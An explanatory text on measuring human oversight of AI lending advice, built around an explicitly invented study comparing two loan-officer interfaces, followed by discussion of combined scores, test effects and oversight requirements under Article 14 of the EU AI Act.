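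### A study of two loan interfaces

The following study and its results are invented. A group of banks wants to compare two interfaces for the same lending model. Verdict First shows the model's recommendation above the applicant's file. File First shows the file for a minute, with a list of facts that count for and against repayment, and then shows the recommendation.

The researchers randomly assign 420 loan officers to three groups of 140, one for each interface and one without AI. They use 40 old loans with known results. The model was right on all 40, and officers in a pilot study were right 75% of the time. For each officer, a computer reverses the AI's recommendation on ten randomly chosen loans, so the AI is right on 30 of the 40, the same 75% as the pilot officers. The researchers tell the officers this figure and the payment rule in advance, so they have a fair basis for deciding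 how much to trust the advice.

Another 12 tasks ask officers to choose between two equally safe applicants, with a coin deciding which one the AI recommends. The study runs in this order:

1. Officers judge 20 other files alone and divide 100 points among their lending priorities. A random half of each group also answer intervention questions, such as how many borrowers would default if the bank gave them new phone numbers.
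2. They practise for four weeks with their assigned interface, or without AI.
3. They judge the 40 files and make the 12 choices. Nobody has to give an answer before seeing the advice.
4. They rate how much in control they felt and estimate how many wrong recommendations they accepted.
5. A week later, they judge 20 new files without AI, and everyone answers the intervention questions.
6. The researchers explain which recommendations they had reversed or randomised.

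Officers answer the questions about control after making their decisions, so the questions can't prompt them to start overruling the AI. Researchers don't need to record what each officer would decide before seeing the AI's advice, because the group without AI shows what officers would have decided.

For the sample size, the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how often officers decide correctly against wrong advice. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of officers per group is

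$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

Here $p$ is the expected rate of right decisions (0.5), $d$ is the difference to detect (0.10) and $m$ is the number of planted errors each officer sees (10). $\rho$ is how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1, which the researchers guess is 0.2 based on the pilot. This gives 110 officers per group, or about 140 if one in five drops out. Treating every decision as if it came from a different person would wrongly give 40 per group.

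The invented results are:

| Measure | No AI | Verdict First | File First | Better interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, all 40 files | 75% | 81% | 79% | Verdict First |
| Right decisions when the advice was right | 75% | 94% | 86% | Verdict First |
| Right decisions when the advice was wrong | 75% | 42% | 58% | File First |
| Chose the applicant picked by the coin | 50% | 69% | 58% | File First |
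| Choices that fitted stated priorities | 78% | 66% | 74% | File First |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 | Verdict First |
| Average error on intervention questions (borrowers per 100) | 8 | 8 | 11 | Verdict First |
| Right decisions alone, a week later | 76% | 67% | 75% | File First |

(In the group without AI, the rows for right and wrong advice use recommendations that the computer generated but didn't show.)

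The difference of two percentage points in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, but it conceals two larger differences. Verdict First made officers more likely to follow good advice, and File First made them more likely to resist bad advice. Which interface is more accurate therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If $q$ is that share and officers behave the same way whatever its value, Verdict First is more accurate when

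$$94q + 42(1-q) > 86q + 58(1-q)$$

This holds whenever the AI is right on more than two-thirds of files. With a model that is right on 90% of files, people would decide correctly on 89% of files with Verdict First and 83% with File First. The model alone would do better than either, so accuracy would be a poor reason to choose either interface over letting the model decide.

Officers with Verdict First felt more in control, but the coin affected their choices more. A bank that had only asked them how they felt would have chosen the interface that left them with less control. Officers with File First became worse at predicting the effects of interventions, possibly because its list of facts led them to treat a new phone number as a cause of default. The bank could reword the list and test again.

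If the bank employs officers to catch what the model misses, it should prefer File First despite the lower ratings. If it mainly wants them to follow an accurate model, it should prefer Verdict First, but then it shouldn't describe the officers as an independent check.

### The weights inside a single score

A manager who wants one number for each interface could average the percentage of correct decisions when the advice was wrong with felt control, rescaled from 0 to 100. With equal weights, File First scores 61.5 and Verdict First 59.3. If felt control gets twice the weight, Verdict First scores 65.1 and File First 62.7. With the same results, File First ranks higher only if correct decisions against wrong advice get more than about 42% of the weight.

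Accuracy is also a combined score. The researchers reversed 10 of the 40 recommendations, so files with correct advice make up 75% of the score and files with wrong advice make up 25%. If they had reversed 20 and the officers had behaved the same way, File First would have been ahead by 72% to 68%.

A table of separate results avoids this. If a bank has to choose one interface, it could set minimums instead, for example by ruling out any interface with which officers decide correctly in less than half of the cases where the advice is wrong. Only File First would pass. The minimum is as much a value judgement as a weight, but readers can see it and object to it. Researchers who use a combined score should at least publish the weights and say how far they could change before the other interface won.

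### When the test changes the behaviour

Officers who see a wrong recommendation in one of every four files will probably learn to watch for errors, but they might miss one after a better model has made none for three months. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning officers to see errors in either one in four files or one in 20, although studying the rarer errors would require many more files.

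Asking officers about causes beforehand might make them look for causes, so only half of each group answered the intervention questions at the start. The researchers can estimate the effect of asking by comparing the two halves' later answers.

The instructions and the time limit also matter. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. They knew their task was to find mistakes, and many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. A loan officer with a queue of customers may check far less, so a bank should test its officers under their normal workload.

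Rewarding people on a measure also changes their behaviour. If a bank pays officers for overruling the model, some will overrule it at random. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check decision timestamps for signs of inattention. That could work for old records, but officers who knew about the check could leave each file open for longer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026, which lists five things that the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do. The Act doesn't say how to test any of them, but the measures for decision support suggest some ways:

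| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test for loan officers |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Pick out the applicants the model is most likely to misjudge; notice a planted fault, such as incomes in the wrong currency |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Decide on files with planted errors, then estimate how many wrong recommendations they accepted |
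| Interpret the output correctly | Say how many of 100 applicants with a 30% risk score should default, and what the score doesn't show |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Overrule planted errors under a normal workload, with a check that the bank carries out the officer's decision |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt it during an unannounced drill, with a record of the time taken and the state it ends in |

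Measuring awareness of over-reliance takes two figures, the number of errors people accepted and the number they think they accepted, because people can know about the bias and still fall for it. In the invented study, officers with Verdict First accepted almost six of the ten planted errors on average. If they guessed that they had accepted two, they were unaware of most of the errors they had accepted. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the awareness requirement as a duty to display a notice, but argue that a notice isn't enough because the article requires effective oversight.

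People's ability to override a system also depends on their working conditions. The Polish job-centre clerks had an override option, but they lacked the time to use it and feared their supervisors. Much of this is outside a software provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

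For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Researchers could test whether the checks are separate by planting false matches. Two people who each catch 60% of false matches would together catch 84% if they work independently, but only 60% if one copies the other.

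Passing all these tests wouldn't establish full agency. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it treats control mainly as a means to better results. It doesn't cover whether an officer's reasons are her own, or whether she knows what causes borrowers to default.

The tests also wouldn't settle most disputes about a single loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision is rarely enough to prove over-reliance, and that recreating the conditions in a later experiment would probably cost too much. They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now, and leave open whether standardised tests will become available and useful in court.

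Banks have some time to prepare for the EU AI Act's rules on credit assessment, which the National Law Review notes is among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules for these uses begin to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lists the late preparation of technical standards among the reasons compliance had become harder than expected. It also includes Article 14 among the subjects for official guidelines.

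According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for human oversight and other areas. Once such a standard is officially recognized, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The draft on oversight came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comments until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a clause titled "Testing for automation bias" but does not include a measure. The clause shares a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for a detailed test. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a separate international draft with guidance on human oversight, and that public listing does not mention a measure either.

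If a standard only required providers to test for automation bias, a provider could plant errors that anyone would notice, such as a negative income, and report that its users caught nearly all of them. To prevent this, the standard would have to specify how hard the errors are to spot, how often they occur and how much time people have to find them.
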